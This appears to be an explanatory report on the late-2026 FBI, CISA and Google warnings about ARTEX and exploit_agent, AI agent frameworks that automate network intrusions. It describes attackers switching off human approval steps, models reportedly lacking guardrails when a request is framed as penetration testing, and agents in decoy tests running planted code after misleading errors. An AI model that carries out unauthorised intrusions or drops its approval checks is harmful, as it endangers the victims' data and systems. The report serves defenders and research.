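# The FBI's warning on automated cyberattacks and Google's autonomous-attack report, November 2026

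## What was published, and the terms needed to read it

The US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) warned on 13 November 2026 that attackers were using ARTEX, an AI hacking tool, to automate break-ins from the first scan of a target to the theft of its data. The warning, *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), is a technical document for people who defend computer networks. On 16 November, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a different tool, exploit_agent, which the company's researchers had found on an exposed server. Matthews (2026) explained in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* that exploit_agent examines software updates, works out which weaknesses they fix and attacks computers that lack the update, without a hacker directing each step.

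ARTEX and exploit_agent are separate programs. Google has written about both, and it published its article on ARTEX, *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), on 30 October. Both programs automate work that intruders have done by hand for decades, and most of the terms in the notices come from that manual work.

### The stages of a break-in

A hypothetical wholesaler of medical supplies has an online shop, a portal where suppliers check their orders, and a few hundred office computers. A threat actor, any person or group that carries out or attempts cyberattacks, wants the customer records. The intrusion will go through roughly the stages that the FBI used to sort its observations of ARTEX. The FBI also tagged those observations with codes from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. Security writers call such methods TTPs, short for tactics, techniques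 and procedures.

The threat actor starts by scanning the wholesaler's machines. Every machine on the internet has an IP address, a number that other machines use to reach it. The threat actor sends requests to the wholesaler's addresses, notes which ones respond, and learns from the responses what software is running and often which version. This stage also includes guessing the names of hidden web pages and looking up who registered the company's domain names. None of this does damage, and machines on the open internet receive such requests all day. Here the threat actor learns something useful: the wholesaler's supplier portal runs an old version of a file-sharing program.

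To get in, the threat actor needs a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software or its configuration. Flaws in widely used products normally receive a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, which consists of a year and a serial number, as in CVE-2026-33017. A mistake in one company's own website normally gets no number, so a count of CVEs misses some of the ways into a network. An exploit is the code or procedure that uses a vulnerability, and a patch is the maker's fix.

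A flaw that attackers exploit before the maker knows about it is a zero-day, because the maker has had no days to fix it. Once the maker discloses the flaw, usually with a patch, it becomes an n-day, and anyone who has not installed the patch is still at risk. Attackers can also study the patch to learn where the flaw was, which is the idea behind exploit_agent. The wholesaler's portal has an n-day, since the patch came out three weeks ago and nobody has applied it.

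The threat actor might not have needed an exploit, because someone with a stolen credential can log in without breaking any software. A credential is anything that proves identity to a system, such as a password, a cryptographic key or an access token (a string of characters that a program uses in place of a password). A login with a stolen credential looks much like an employee's.

A restart or a late patch could shut the intruder out again, so the next step is to establish a foothold, a way to keep access. On the wholesaler's portal, the threat actor leaves a web shell, a small script that sits among the site's ordinary files and runs whatever commands arrive in a web request. Other intruders install a remote-control program that connects to their own server, a setup called command and control (C2), or create a new account and log in normally.

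The web shell has only the portal software's limited rights, so it can read the portal's files but can't open the customer database. The threat actor now looks for privileged access, meaning control of an account or system with administrator-level powers. A second vulnerability can provide it, and so can a carelessly stored password. One of the portal's settings files contains the password of the account that makes the nightly backups, and that account can read nearly everything.

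With that password, the threat actor can begin to move between machines, which the FBI lists as "lateral movement". The threat actor first searches again, now from inside the network, to learn which computers and accounts exist. In many offices that run Windows, a central directory holds all the accounts, and servers called domain controllers check each login against it. An intruder who takes over a domain controller can impersonate almost anyone in the company. Defenders who notice the attack at this point turn to containment, which means revoking the stolen credentials and disconnecting the affected machines from the rest to stop the attack from spreading.

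The threat actor finds the customer database, compresses a copy and sends it to an outside server without anyone at the wholesaler noticing. This transfer is called exfiltration in security notices. The threat actor leaves traces, including the server's IP address and the web shell's file name. Each is an indicator of compromise (IOC), a sign of a possible attack, and other companies can search their own records for it.

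Penetration testers do nearly all of this for a living. They attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses, and they use many of the same programs as criminals. ARTEX began as a penetration-testing tool, which its developer said was for authorised work only.

### What a language model adds

Attackers have automated their work for decades with scripts, which are fixed lists of instructions that a computer carries out in order. A script might send a request to each of ten thousand addresses, then send the exploit wherever the reply contains a certain version number. Scripts are fast and cost almost nothing to run, but they can handle only the situations their author foresaw. If the wholesaler's portal sits at an unusual address, or its login page has one extra field, the script records a failure and a person has to work out why.

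A language model is a program trained on a large amount of text that produces new text in response to input. It cannot act on a network by itself. An AI agent is a program that connects a language model to software tools and runs it in a loop. The user states a goal in ordinary language. The model proposes an action, such as a scan. The program runs the action and returns the output, which the model uses to choose the next action. The loop repeats until the agent reaches the goal, ends the attempt or hits a limit the user has set. An error message would stop a simple script, but the model can use it to choose its next action.

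Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, documented a campaign that shows this difference clearly. A Chinese-speaking threat actor ran the language model DeepSeek inside a program named Hermes Agent and gave it instructions through the messaging app Telegram. Deepwatch, another security company, traced one attack from start to finish in *Active Exploitation, AI-Orchestrated Attacks, RCE, Session Hijacking*. A single message directed the agent to attack Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, through the vulnerability CVE-2026-33017. The exploit failed because the target's configuration did not match what the exploit required. The agent then searched FOFA, a search engine for internet-connected machines, for more valuable targets, chose the automation software n8n, and obtained exploit code that chained two other vulnerabilities.

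No one had written that change of plan into a script. But login barriers stopped the agent's attempts, and the threat actor went back to conventional methods. Unit 42 attributes the campaign's confirmed impact to the manual work, so the case is better evidence of an agent's flexibility than of its success.

Agent programs often pause for a person's approval before they run a command, a safeguard engineers call a "human in the loop". The threat actor in this campaign had reportedly switched it off. Attacks vary widely in how much a person still does, and "autonomous" in a headline can mean anything from an agent that picks its own targets to one that carries out a single stage under supervision.

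An attack framework is software that coordinates one or more agents through the stages of a break-in. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect US government networks and critical infrastructure, calls this an "agentic offensive framework". *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (CISA, 2026) names five: ARTEX, Cairn, PentAGI, HexStrike and Cyber Strike AI. CISA judges that these frameworks let threat actors carry out intrusions faster, target more organisations and try a wider variety of routes, but don't change the techniques they use or the vulnerabilities they target. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's Threat Intelligence Group, similarly told Matthews that attackers are mostly "still going after known, unfixed issues".

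A person who has to read the result of every scan can attend to only a few targets at a time, so many companies with an unpatched portal have escaped harm simply because no attacker got to them. The wholesaler in the example could have been one of these companies. When agents read the results instead, a small group can attack many such companies at once.

### The FBI's notices and where they appear

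The November notice is a FLASH, the FBI's format for technical alerts to defenders. An older FLASH, on the Chinese hacking group APT41, was intended for "cyber security professionals and system administrators". The FBI provided the information in that alert without guarantees, for recipients to use at their own discretion. A FLASH is thus closer to a set of leads than to a finished investigation. It provides methods to watch for and indicators to search for while the attacks may still be going on.

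On 5 December the FBI issued a public service announcement (PSA), a format for a broader readership, which widened its warning from ARTEX to AI attack tools in general. *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) is fairly technical for a PSA and includes about a hundred IP addresses. The FBI asks organisations to investigate these before blocking them, because cloud companies reassign addresses, and one that an attacker used in October may belong to a harmless business by December. The FBI intends the PSA to be read with the FLASH.

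Both notices are on the website of the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). The centre began as the Internet Fraud Complaint Center and took its present name in October 2003 because fraud overlapped so much with other kinds of online crime, according to its own history as reposted in Filigran's *FBI IC3 Industry Alerts* (2026). Businesses can report ransomware, data breaches, intrusions and insider threats to the FBI there, and the same site carries its alerts to industry. The FBI based the technical details in the December PSA on its own investigations and on reports it had received, so attacks that nobody noticed or reported are probably missing.

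Each page of the FLASH is marked TLP:CLEAR. TLP stands for Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels for how widely recipients may share a document. RED restricts it to the individual recipients, AMBER to their organisation and, where necessary, its clients, and GREEN to the wider security community. CLEAR, which replaced WHITE in 2022, allows anyone to share it with anyone. Its use here implies that the FBI was content for attackers to read the notice too. The label doesn't indicate how serious a threat is or how certain the FBI is about it.

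### Why the FBI writes "super intelligence"

Both FBI notices use "super intelligence (SI)" instead of the usual term, "artificial intelligence". Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, attributed the wording to an executive order from the Trump administration. President Donald Trump signed the order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), on 29 September. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, reported that it applies to federal agencies' letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents. It exempts existing rules, contracts and grants.

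The order changed the name "AI" to "SI" but kept the existing definition in US law. However, Trump also gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress. Dickey noted in *AI by any other name?* that existing legal definitions stay as they are for now.

The new name could mislead readers because "superintelligence" typically refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, as Giella (2026) pointed out in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. The "SI" models that the FBI lists as working with ARTEX are publicly available language models such as Claude, GPT and DeepSeek. The FBI is not reporting that criminals have acquired a superintelligence in the usual sense. CISA also follows the order, while some other federal agencies still write "AI". This report uses "AI" except in titles and quotations.

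### Dates

CISA issued its guidance on 30 November, according to *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026), and e-mailed it to subscribers the next day. The FBI wrote that ARTEX had been misused "since at least August", so August is the date of the earliest misuse it knows of.

| Date (2026) | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| July | Developer releases ARTEX | FBI |
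| August | First known misuse of ARTEX | FBI |
| 8 October | Developer withdraws the ARTEX repository | FBI |
| 13 November | FBI issues its FLASH on ARTEX | FBI |
| 16 November | Google publishes its report on exploit_agent | Google |
| 30 November | CISA issues its guidance | Zurier |
| 5 December | FBI issues its PSA on AI attack tools | FBI |

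## What the FBI warned of and what its evidence was

In its November notice, numbered FLASH-20261113-001, the FBI wrote that "a variety of malicious cyber actors" had used ARTEX against organisations around the world since at least August 2026. It listed ten sectors: financial services, government, technology, defence, semiconductors, energy, healthcare, manufacturing, telecommunications and law. It didn't rank them or say how many attacks each had faced, so the list doesn't show which sectors are most at risk.

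The FBI's Dallas office was more specific about the attackers. It wrote on X that both state actors and cybercriminals were using ARTEX to automate attacks, according to KSL's *Expert*, an 18 November article on a Utah news site.

### The four effects

The FBI claimed that ARTEX makes attacks faster, lets a small group attack many targets at once, reduces the skill an attacker needs, and leaves defenders less time to respond.

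According to the FBI, some intruders went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. The FBI did not say how many intrusions were this fast, or how long skilled people would have needed to break into the same networks. Intrusions this fast are possible with ARTEX, but they may be far from typical.

Agents save attackers time in exploitation and in enumeration (listing a network's machines, accounts and services). The FBI reasoned that a small group could therefore run several intrusions at once, on a scale previously out of its reach. It added that ARTEX is good at finding systems that security staff tend to neglect, such as supplier portals, old services and the servers behind mobile apps.

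ARTEX is easy to notice because its agents produce a lot of suspicious traffic, but the FBI warned that defenders may not have enough time to organise a response before the attackers reach their objective. An organisation that detects the attack can still lose its data if nobody responds for a few hours.

The FBI's least publicly supported claim is that people with "minimal technical expertise" can carry out complex attacks with ARTEX. Its list of observed activity describes what the agents did, not the people who ran them. CISA did not mention skill in its own assessment of such frameworks about two weeks later. *ARTEX and beyond* (2026), by the networking company Cisco's security research group, Talos, does support the FBI on this point.

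The FBI presented all these effects as risks, under the heading "Observed Capabilities and Potential Uses", and some of its sentences are about what could happen. For example, it wrote that agents can map which organisations trust each other and use a weak supplier to get into a larger company's network. Its list of observed activity includes something similar, the use of a supplier's credentials to get into another organisation. The list also says that attackers tried several ways of reaching domain controllers, but security software on the victims' machines blocked them.

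### Where the November claims came from

The FBI cited outside research for most of its claims in the FLASH, using reference numbers that run to ten. Journalists' accounts help identify some of the sources. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, attributed one figure, a count of more than 1,600 ARTEX consoles exposed to the internet, to the security company Censys. A console is the control panel used to run the tool.

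Todd's *FBI ARTEX Alert* connected the FBI's two main cases to research by private companies. The security company CrowdStrike reported in early October that someone had used ARTEX against South Korean financial organisations. Two weeks later, Microsoft linked ARTEX to a compromise of ConnectWise Cloud Backup, a service from an IT management software company. The FBI gave the ConnectWise case and the three-hour figure the same reference number, so Microsoft is probably the source of both.

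| Claim in the FLASH | Reference numbers | Probable source |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on ten sectors since August | 1–5 | Several, including Microsoft and Censys |
| Privileged access in under three hours | 2 | Microsoft |
| Compromise of ConnectWise Cloud Backup | 2 | Microsoft |
| Data theft from South Korean financial institutions | 6, 7, 8 | CrowdStrike and others |
| More than 1,600 exposed consoles | 4 | Censys |
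| Chinese AI models most common among attackers | 7, 9 | Possibly Check Point |
| Less skill needed | 3, 9 | Unclear |
| Less time to respond | 2, 3 | Microsoft and one other |
| Many targets at once | None | Possibly the FBI's own judgement |

If this matching is right, the FBI's most striking number, the three-hour figure, comes from Microsoft alone. Microsoft is in a good position to know, because it runs login systems that many of the targets use and records sign-in attempts. But it also sells security products, as do most of the companies that have published research on ARTEX, so they all have some interest in the threat appearing serious. That isn't a reason to dismiss their findings, but a second source for the three-hour figure would be better.

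The FBI may also have had little evidence about which AI models attackers use. It wrote that cheap models from the Chinese company DeepSeek dominate on the ARTEX servers that attackers control. According to Todd, the security company Check Point examined the databases of ten exposed ARTEX servers. If the FBI relied mainly on this work, it generalised from a small sample.

The Censys figure counts consoles, not all of which belong to attackers. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Hacker News, notes that security researchers and professional testers run them too. It also gives a later and much larger count of 8,427 consoles in data collected between 1 June and 24 November, of which 7,596 first appeared after the developer withdrew ARTEX on 8 October. This total covers almost six months, so it isn't directly comparable with the FBI's figure for early November, but it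 supports the FBI's claim that ARTEX kept spreading after the withdrawal.

It is hard to tell what the FBI saw for itself. Its long table of observed methods has no reference numbers, so the entries may come from FBI cases, but the FBI did not say who made the observations. Todd noted that the indicators include servers from a campaign that Microsoft tracks as Storm-3358, so at least some of them overlap with Microsoft's work.

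The FLASH therefore seems to be mainly a compilation. It saves defenders from having to collect the same information from several companies' blogs. The FBI's decision to repeat the findings also adds some support for them, since it could presumably compare them with its own files. But the FLASH and Microsoft's research probably rely on the same evidence for the three-hour figure, so they shouldn't be counted as two independent confirmations.

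### A change in the ConnectWise claim

The FBI seems to have weakened one of its claims within a week. It originally wrote that the ConnectWise compromise "enabled access to more than 2,250 downstream tenants", meaning the separate Microsoft 365 environments of ConnectWise's customers. *ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework Advisory* (gHale, 2026) repeated that wording on 17 November. Two days later, a local news site's reprint of the FLASH, *FBI warning* (Hays Post, 2026), instead described "attempted sign-ins to" the same number of tenants.

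The rest of the reprint follows the FBI's text almost word for word, so an editor at the news site probably didn't make the change. The FBI doesn't appear to have announced a correction. An attempted sign-in can fail, so the attackers may have got into far fewer than 2,250 tenants. Articles from the first few days, including Todd's, still have the stronger version.

### What changed in December

The FBI issued its second notice, I-120526-PSA, to update the methods and indicators in the first. The main change was that the FBI now applied its warning to the whole class of tools and described ARTEX as "one example of a broader shift toward SI-driven, largely automated cyberattacks". CISA had already taken this wider view in its alert five days earlier.

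The FBI also added law enforcement as a target. It had already included government among the ten sectors in November, although some headlines in December gave the impression that government was a new target.

In *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*, Constantin (2026) counts 102 IP addresses among the new indicators. The FBI also described some behaviour common to AI agents, such as quickly changing a failed request, and some signs that point to ARTEX in particular. This distinction was unnecessary in the FLASH, which covered only one tool.

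For its December notice, the FBI also used different evidence, drawn from its own investigations and from reports it had received. According to Todd, the FBI had asked victims in November to report certain traces, including unexpected connections to AI companies' services and unusual bills for AI use. Some of the reports it used in December may have been responses to that request.

The FBI also described files from the attackers' own servers, including scripts for guessing passwords and saved replies from the login systems they had tested. Someone must have examined those servers, though the FBI did not say who. The files are the most direct evidence in either notice, but they are mostly evidence of attempts. The only reply the FBI quoted is a refusal with an instruction to sign in first.

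The PSA is also partly second-hand. The FBI attached numbered notes to several details, including one of the signs of ARTEX and some of the advice, and repeated the November list of neglected systems almost unchanged.

### August and October

The start dates in the two notices seem to conflict. In November the FBI wrote that attackers had used ARTEX since at least August. In December it wrote that they had run AI-enabled campaigns "since at least October", but attacks with ARTEX are also AI-enabled.

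Both statements can be true, because campaigns that began in August had also been going on since "at least" October. The FBI probably also meant a different set of attacks, since it described the PSA as an update on "recent" ones. October may be the earliest date among the cases that produced the new indicators, or the month when attackers first targeted law enforcement.

The two notices may also give different dates because they drew on different sources. The sentence with the August date has five reference numbers, so the FBI took the date at least partly from outside research. For the PSA it drew more on victims' reports, and few victims could have recognised an ARTEX attack before CrowdStrike described one in early October. Reports to the FBI could therefore have started in October even though the attacks had started earlier. The FBI didn't explain the difference, but the PSA isn't evidence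 that AI-enabled attacks began in October.

### What the FBI left out

In the PSA, the FBI did not say which US agencies the attackers had targeted, announce any arrests or charges, or identify anyone responsible, as Skinner pointed out. ThreatRoundup added that the FBI did not say how many incidents there were. The FBI was a little more specific in the FLASH, where it named ConnectWise and estimated that attackers had taken the personal information of about 67,000 people in South Korea.

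Microsoft made the clearest attribution, linking the ConnectWise compromise to Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state. Todd reported that Microsoft has also cautioned that many unrelated attackers use ARTEX, so its presence in a network is weak evidence of who is behind an attack. This may be why the FBI described the attackers in such general terms. It may also have wanted to protect ongoing investigations or victims who had come forward.

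For attacks on American government bodies, CISA is a better source than the FBI. The FBI's PSA mentions the US government in its title, but its sentence about targets covers organisations worldwide. CISA wrote that it had "observed and responded to numerous incidents" in the United States, at federal civilian agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organisations. CISA was describing its own work rather than relying on a company's account. It gave no number either, and "numerous" could mean a dozen or several hundred.

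Neither agency compared attacks that used AI agents with attacks that didn't, so readers can't tell from their notices whether AI tools play a part in 1% of serious intrusions or in half of them. The FBI also made claims about speed but gave no typical time for an attack without AI to compare them with.

### How the press and security companies responded

Most news articles closely followed the FBI's text, but a few went beyond it. Greig wrote that attackers were using ARTEX to breach "dozens of critical sectors", but the FBI had listed ten. After reporting the PSA, Skinner included a paragraph on recent technology outages at Microsoft and several federal agencies. She added that officials blamed technical faults for most of them, and she reported no evidence that AI tools had caused any.

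Security companies generally accepted the warning, and some used it to argue for changes in organisations' security. Morey Haber of BeyondTrust told Todd that ARTEX was mostly "logging in with keys it finds lying around", and that the real problem was poor control over accounts and their permissions. Collin Hogue-Spears of Black Duck pointed to passwords that a company's own programmers had left in their code, a problem that no software maker's patch will fix. Both comments fit the FBI's list of observed activity, which includes leaked credentials, weak administrator passwords and services that required no login.

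Adam Marre of the security company Arctic Wolf told KSL that small businesses could no longer assume they were too obscure to attack. This follows from what the FBI wrote about attackers running many intrusions at once. Marre also said that attackers had found "orders of magnitude" more vulnerabilities in 2026 than in earlier years. That is a much stronger claim, and the article gives no figures for it.

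The word "autonomous" also caused some confusion. ThreatRoundup emphasised that people still choose the targets and supervise the attacks. The FBI had written in November that ARTEX needs little human involvement once someone has set the objective. ThreatRoundup and the FBI agree that a person decides whom to attack, but neither specifies how closely that person monitors the attack.

### Whether the FBI and Google coordinated

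Google published its report on exploit_agent three days after the FLASH. The report also discusses ARTEX, Cairn, PentAGI and CyberStrikeAI, but the FBI wrote the FLASH about ARTEX alone. exploit_agent attacks computers that lack a patch, whereas many of the ways in that the FBI listed, such as a leaked password, don't depend on missing patches. An organisation that installed every update on the day it came out would therefore be much safer from exploit_agent but only somewhat safer from ARTEX.

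There is no public sign that the FBI and Google planned their warnings together. In *Agentic AI frameworks push hacking threat to ‘inflection point,’ Google warns*, Geller (2026) presented Google as the "latest high-profile authority" to raise the alarm, not as a partner in a joint release. Agencies often give credit when they work together. CISA, for example, acknowledged a contribution from the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security in its alert. CISA also recommended both the FLASH and Google's October article on ARTEX to its readers. The FBI may have used that article as one of its ten sources, but that would not show that it coordinated with Google.

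The short gap between the two warnings is not suspicious either, because ARTEX had been in the news since early October and many organisations were writing about it. Microsoft published an article on 6 November, and Cisco Talos and Amazon published theirs on the same day as the FLASH.

Some coverage merged the two warnings. Shaw (2026), in *Google Threat Intelligence Group flags 4 agentic threat tools*, wrote that Google and its subsidiary Mandiant had "issued an FBI cyber attack warning". The website also tagged the article "fbi cyber attack warning", so the phrase may be there to attract people searching for the FBI's notice. No one has shown that the FBI had any part in Google's report.

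Press references to an FBI warning in the week after the FLASH could in principle mean another statement, but the known candidates, the Dallas office's post on X and the reprint in Hays Post, both repeat the warning about ARTEX. Constantin mentions an FBI campaign called Countershift but doesn't date it or connect it with Google. No FBI warning about exploit_agent from that week has come to light. In articles that place the FBI's warning "alongside" Google's, the word refers only to timing.

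## How ARTEX carries out a break-in

ARTEX runs on its user's own server. The user opens a console in a web browser, connects a language model and names a target. In *ARTEX, go hack yourself*, Joensen (2026) tested this on the domain of Baldur, the Danish security company where Joensen works as a consultant. Once ARTEX had a domain name and a model, it planned and ran the attack without anyone directing the individual steps.

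### From a goal to a command

According to Cox (2026), in *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’*, ARTEX takes a goal in ordinary language and creates a group of agents to pursue it, each focused on a different kind of hacking task. In the earlier example of the medical wholesaler, an attacker might tell ARTEX to get the company's customer records. ARTEX would divide this into smaller tasks, such as listing the company's machines, examining its websites and trying any passwords it finds.

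Each agent works in the usual loop of proposing an action, running it and reading the result. A success can change the plan for the whole attack. For example, if one agent finds a password in the supplier portal's files, the others can try it on the company's other systems.

ARTEX carries out a break-in without pausing for approval. Café Security Research read the source code and found that the engine includes an approval step, but ARTEX skips it for every agent. The Hacker News' *ARTEX AI Hacking Tool Used by Cybercriminals Can Be Hacked* (2026) describes this review and two laboratory tests, one of them Joensen's. The user can watch the attack, but it continues even if they don't.

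### The models that ARTEX uses

ARTEX has no language model of its own. It sends its requests to an outside company's model, which the user chooses and normally pays for. The FBI lists Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, DeepSeek, GLM, Grok and Kimi as compatible models.

The FBI says DeepSeek's Flash models dominate among attackers because they are capable enough for the work, are relatively cheap, and lack "observable guardrails when framed for penetration testing". Price matters because every pass through the loop is another paid request, and an attacker may have many agents working on many targets at once. A slightly weaker model that costs much less can be the better choice because the attacker can afford more failed attempts.

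The FBI's point about guardrails reflects a problem every AI company has. Companies train their models to refuse harmful requests, but a penetration tester and a thief may ask for the same scan in the same words. The difference is whether the target's owner has agreed, which the model usually can't check. If the model accepts users' claims that they have permission, it will help both of them.

Two cases that CrowdStrike investigated fit the FBI's account, though two cases from one company are weak evidence for a claim about attackers in general. Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026) quotes CrowdStrike's finding that ARTEX mainly used DeepSeek v4.1-flash in the attacks on South Korean banks. The attacker also used GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6 in Claude Code, Anthropic's program for running agents, which can work with other companies' models. CrowdStrike's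 *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes a second attacker who combined ARTEX with DeepSeek and another commercial model.

Some attackers don't pay for their models, so low prices would matter less to them. Greig reported that Amazon found groups using ARTEX to steal access keys for AI models, then using the stolen keys to run the search for more. In the South Korean case, CrowdStrike thought the attacker had probably bought access to DeepSeek through a reseller, which could make it harder for the model's maker to identify the customer.

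Because the model is separate from ARTEX, an attacker may simply switch to another model if an AI company closes their account. ARTEX can also become more capable without changes to its code, since users can connect newer models as they come out.

### What the FBI observed at each stage

The FBI's list of observed activity combines several attacks, so any one attack may have included only some of what is listed. The FBI also didn't say how many times each method worked. A typical attack seems to be simpler than the full list. According to TechSpot's *FBI says hackers are using an autonomous AI tool* (2026), ARTEX usually scans a network quickly, gets in through a simple flaw or a stolen password, and then targets databases and mailboxes.

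**Scanning and testing credentials.** Some of the activity the FBI placed in the first stage involved credentials the attackers already had. A stolen cloud key doesn't show what it can access, so the agents ran many small checks, some of which took less than a second. Cloud services let customers test whether an action would succeed without carrying it out, and the agents used this feature to map each key's permissions. They also wrote and deleted small test files. A person could do the same, but the work is tedious, and someone with hundreds of stolen keys might never finish.

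The agents also guessed the names of hidden web pages, in one case with more than 500 requests, and looked up a victim's geographic location.

**Getting in.** Many of the flaws the agents used were in websites and programs that companies had set up for themselves. Some let anyone upload files, and some gave out data without a login. In other cases, programmers had left an administrator's password in code that the website sends to every visitor's browser. These mistakes can be easy to exploit once found. An attacker with limited time would probably start with a company's main website, but agents can try everything, including neglected supplier portals and old services.

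The agents also exploited trust between companies. Businesses that work together often link their login systems so that one company's employees can use some of the other's systems without a second account. An intruder with a supplier's password can then enter the customer's network and appear to be a legitimate user. The FBI saw this happen with a supplier's stolen credentials and with a partner's cloud account that had permission to enter the victim's. In another case, agents used exposed cloud credentials to alter the system an organisation used to distribute its iPhone apps. Such changes could let an attacker reach everyone who installs the apps.

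To keep access, the agents installed web shells and freely available remote-control programs, and took over accounts by resetting their passwords. They also added new credentials to applications that already had permission to use a company's cloud data. These credentials are easy to miss. A company that discovers a break-in will probably change its employees' passwords, but that doesn't change an application's credentials, so the intruder may still be able to get in.

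**Seeking administrator rights.** In cloud systems, the agents started new virtual machines and assigned them powerful roles, which gave anyone in control of a machine the same powers. They also created administrator accounts and copied passwords out of databases. One victim had not changed the secret keys that its software used to sign login tokens, and the agents used those keys to forge an administrator's token. In at least one Windows network, they stole the key that protects the central directory's login system, which allows an intruder to impersonate almost any user.

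**Searching and moving inside the network.** The agents listed more than 110,000 entries in a victim's Windows directory. They read stored administrator passwords for individual machines. They also listed Windows computers without CrowdStrike's security software, presumably because attacking those was less likely to trigger an alarm.

### Where ARTEX failed

The FBI recorded one important failure. AI agents tried four methods to reach domain controllers, but endpoint protection, which is security software on individual computers, blocked them. The methods were well known, and this software can recognise them whether a person or an AI agent uses them.

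ARTEX may still be able to defeat a Windows network. It got much further in at least one case, where it stole the directory's key, probably at a different organisation or by a route that the software didn't cover. The agents also looked for unprotected computers, so they may target a few old servers that an organisation has left without the software.

Agents can also attack the wrong target. Companies often keep old domain records that point to servers they no longer own, and Joensen warned that a tool which attacks every name under a company's domain could easily attack someone else's server. In Joensen's test, a false record led ARTEX to attack itself. The code review found that one reason for such mistakes is that ARTEX doesn't check its agents' commands against the "scope", the agreed list of systems that penetration testers have permission to attack. ARTEX applies the scope only to its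 own records.

The laboratory tests also showed that a target can counterattack. Joensen planted a fake leaked key that directed an agent to a script on Baldur's server. The agent at first refused to run the script because it looked unsafe. But when the server returned misleading error messages, the agent treated the problem as an ordinary fault and ran the script, which gave Joensen control of part of the ARTEX system. The agent was easier to deceive because it could work around errors, an ability that makes agents more useful than simple scripts.

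NebuSec, an AI security company in San Francisco, got similar results with decoy websites. Agents ran NebuSec's code in 33 of 36 attempts, typically during routine tasks such as opening a backup. The code ran in the same part of the system that holds the ARTEX user's passwords and keys. But the agents ignored all eight direct instructions that NebuSec planted. NebuSec chose the scenarios itself, and The Hacker News cautioned that its success rate doesn't show how many real attackers such decoys would catch.

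### Release, withdrawal and copies

A developer using the name Autumn-27 published ARTEX on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The FBI dates the release to July 2026 and Greig to August. The FBI estimates that within ten weeks ARTEX gained 1,500 to 2,000 stars, which users give to projects they like or want to find again. If those ten weeks ended when the developer withdrew ARTEX on 8 October, it was released at the very end of July, and the two dates may be only a few days apart.

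The withdrawal came a day after CrowdStrike linked ARTEX to the South Korean attacks in *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026). In a statement on GitHub, the developer denied any connection with the attacks and said that malicious use was "entirely counter to my original intent". Cox reported that the developer also promised to stop updating ARTEX and to keep its code private.

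By then other people had copies. Someone published an English translation on the day of the withdrawal, and by 24 November it had nearly 18,500 stars, roughly ten times the FBI's estimate for the original. GitHub users had also made more than 6,900 editable copies of the translation, known as forks. These figures come from The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026). Stars and forks don't show that anyone has run the program, but many people did. The number of new consoles appearing on the internet rose from fewer than ten a week in August to between 900 and 1,300 a week after the withdrawal.

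As The Hacker News pointed out, this growth is the opposite of what the withdrawal was supposed to achieve, but the withdrawal may not have caused it. The attacks on South Korean banks became international news in the same week, and the Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026) named ARTEX on the day of the withdrawal. Many people probably first heard of the tool that week and would have looked for it even if it had not been withdrawn. The figures do show that removing the original did not stop the tool from spreading.

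A paid version, ARTEX PRO, is also circulating. It may not come from the original developer, since the FBI didn't identify the seller and The Hacker News lists a program with almost the same name among the renamed copies. One copy contained a backdoor, a hidden way for someone else to get into the user's system, according to YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026).

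### How many consoles there are

The FBI's figure of more than 1,600 exposed consoles comes from Censys research. *ARTEX* (Lake, 2026), the Censys article on that research, gives a figure of 1,465 machines. The FBI may have used a later count, since Censys revised the article on 9 November, four days after publishing it. The FBI may also have counted consoles instead of machines, since one machine can run several.

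The security company Intezer got the much larger figure of 8,427 by searching internet scans from another company, Validin, for the small icon that ARTEX consoles display in a browser tab. The search also found translated and renamed copies because they use the same icon.

| Count | Research by | Date or period (2026) | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,465 | Censys | Published 5 November | Machines with an exposed console |
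| Over 1,600 | Censys, as cited by the FBI | Early November | Exposed consoles |
| About 4,200 | Intezer | Last week of the data, to 24 November | Consoles online that week |
| 8,427 | Intezer | 1 June to 24 November | Every IP address where a console appeared |

The two main counts don't contradict each other, and most of the gap between them could come from their different methods. Censys seems to have counted the consoles online at about the same time, while Intezer counted all those that appeared over almost six months. Most consoles don't last long, and half of those in Intezer's data were reachable for eight days or less. At the weekly rates Intezer found, its running total would have been between 4,400 and 6,000 by 5 November, when Censys published its count of 1,465.

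Intezer's figure of 4,200 for a single week is a better comparison with the Censys count. It suggests that the number of active consoles grew considerably during November. But some of the difference may come from the scanning methods, and a week's total will include consoles that were never online at the same time.

These figures can't show how many attackers use ARTEX, because researchers such as Joensen and NebuSec run consoles too, and one attacker may run several. Intezer also counted IP addresses, so a console that moved to a new server appears twice. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* reported that at least a tenth of some 1,400 exposed consoles were in use alongside other malicious tools. That is a reason to suspect those consoles, but it doesn't show who runs the rest.

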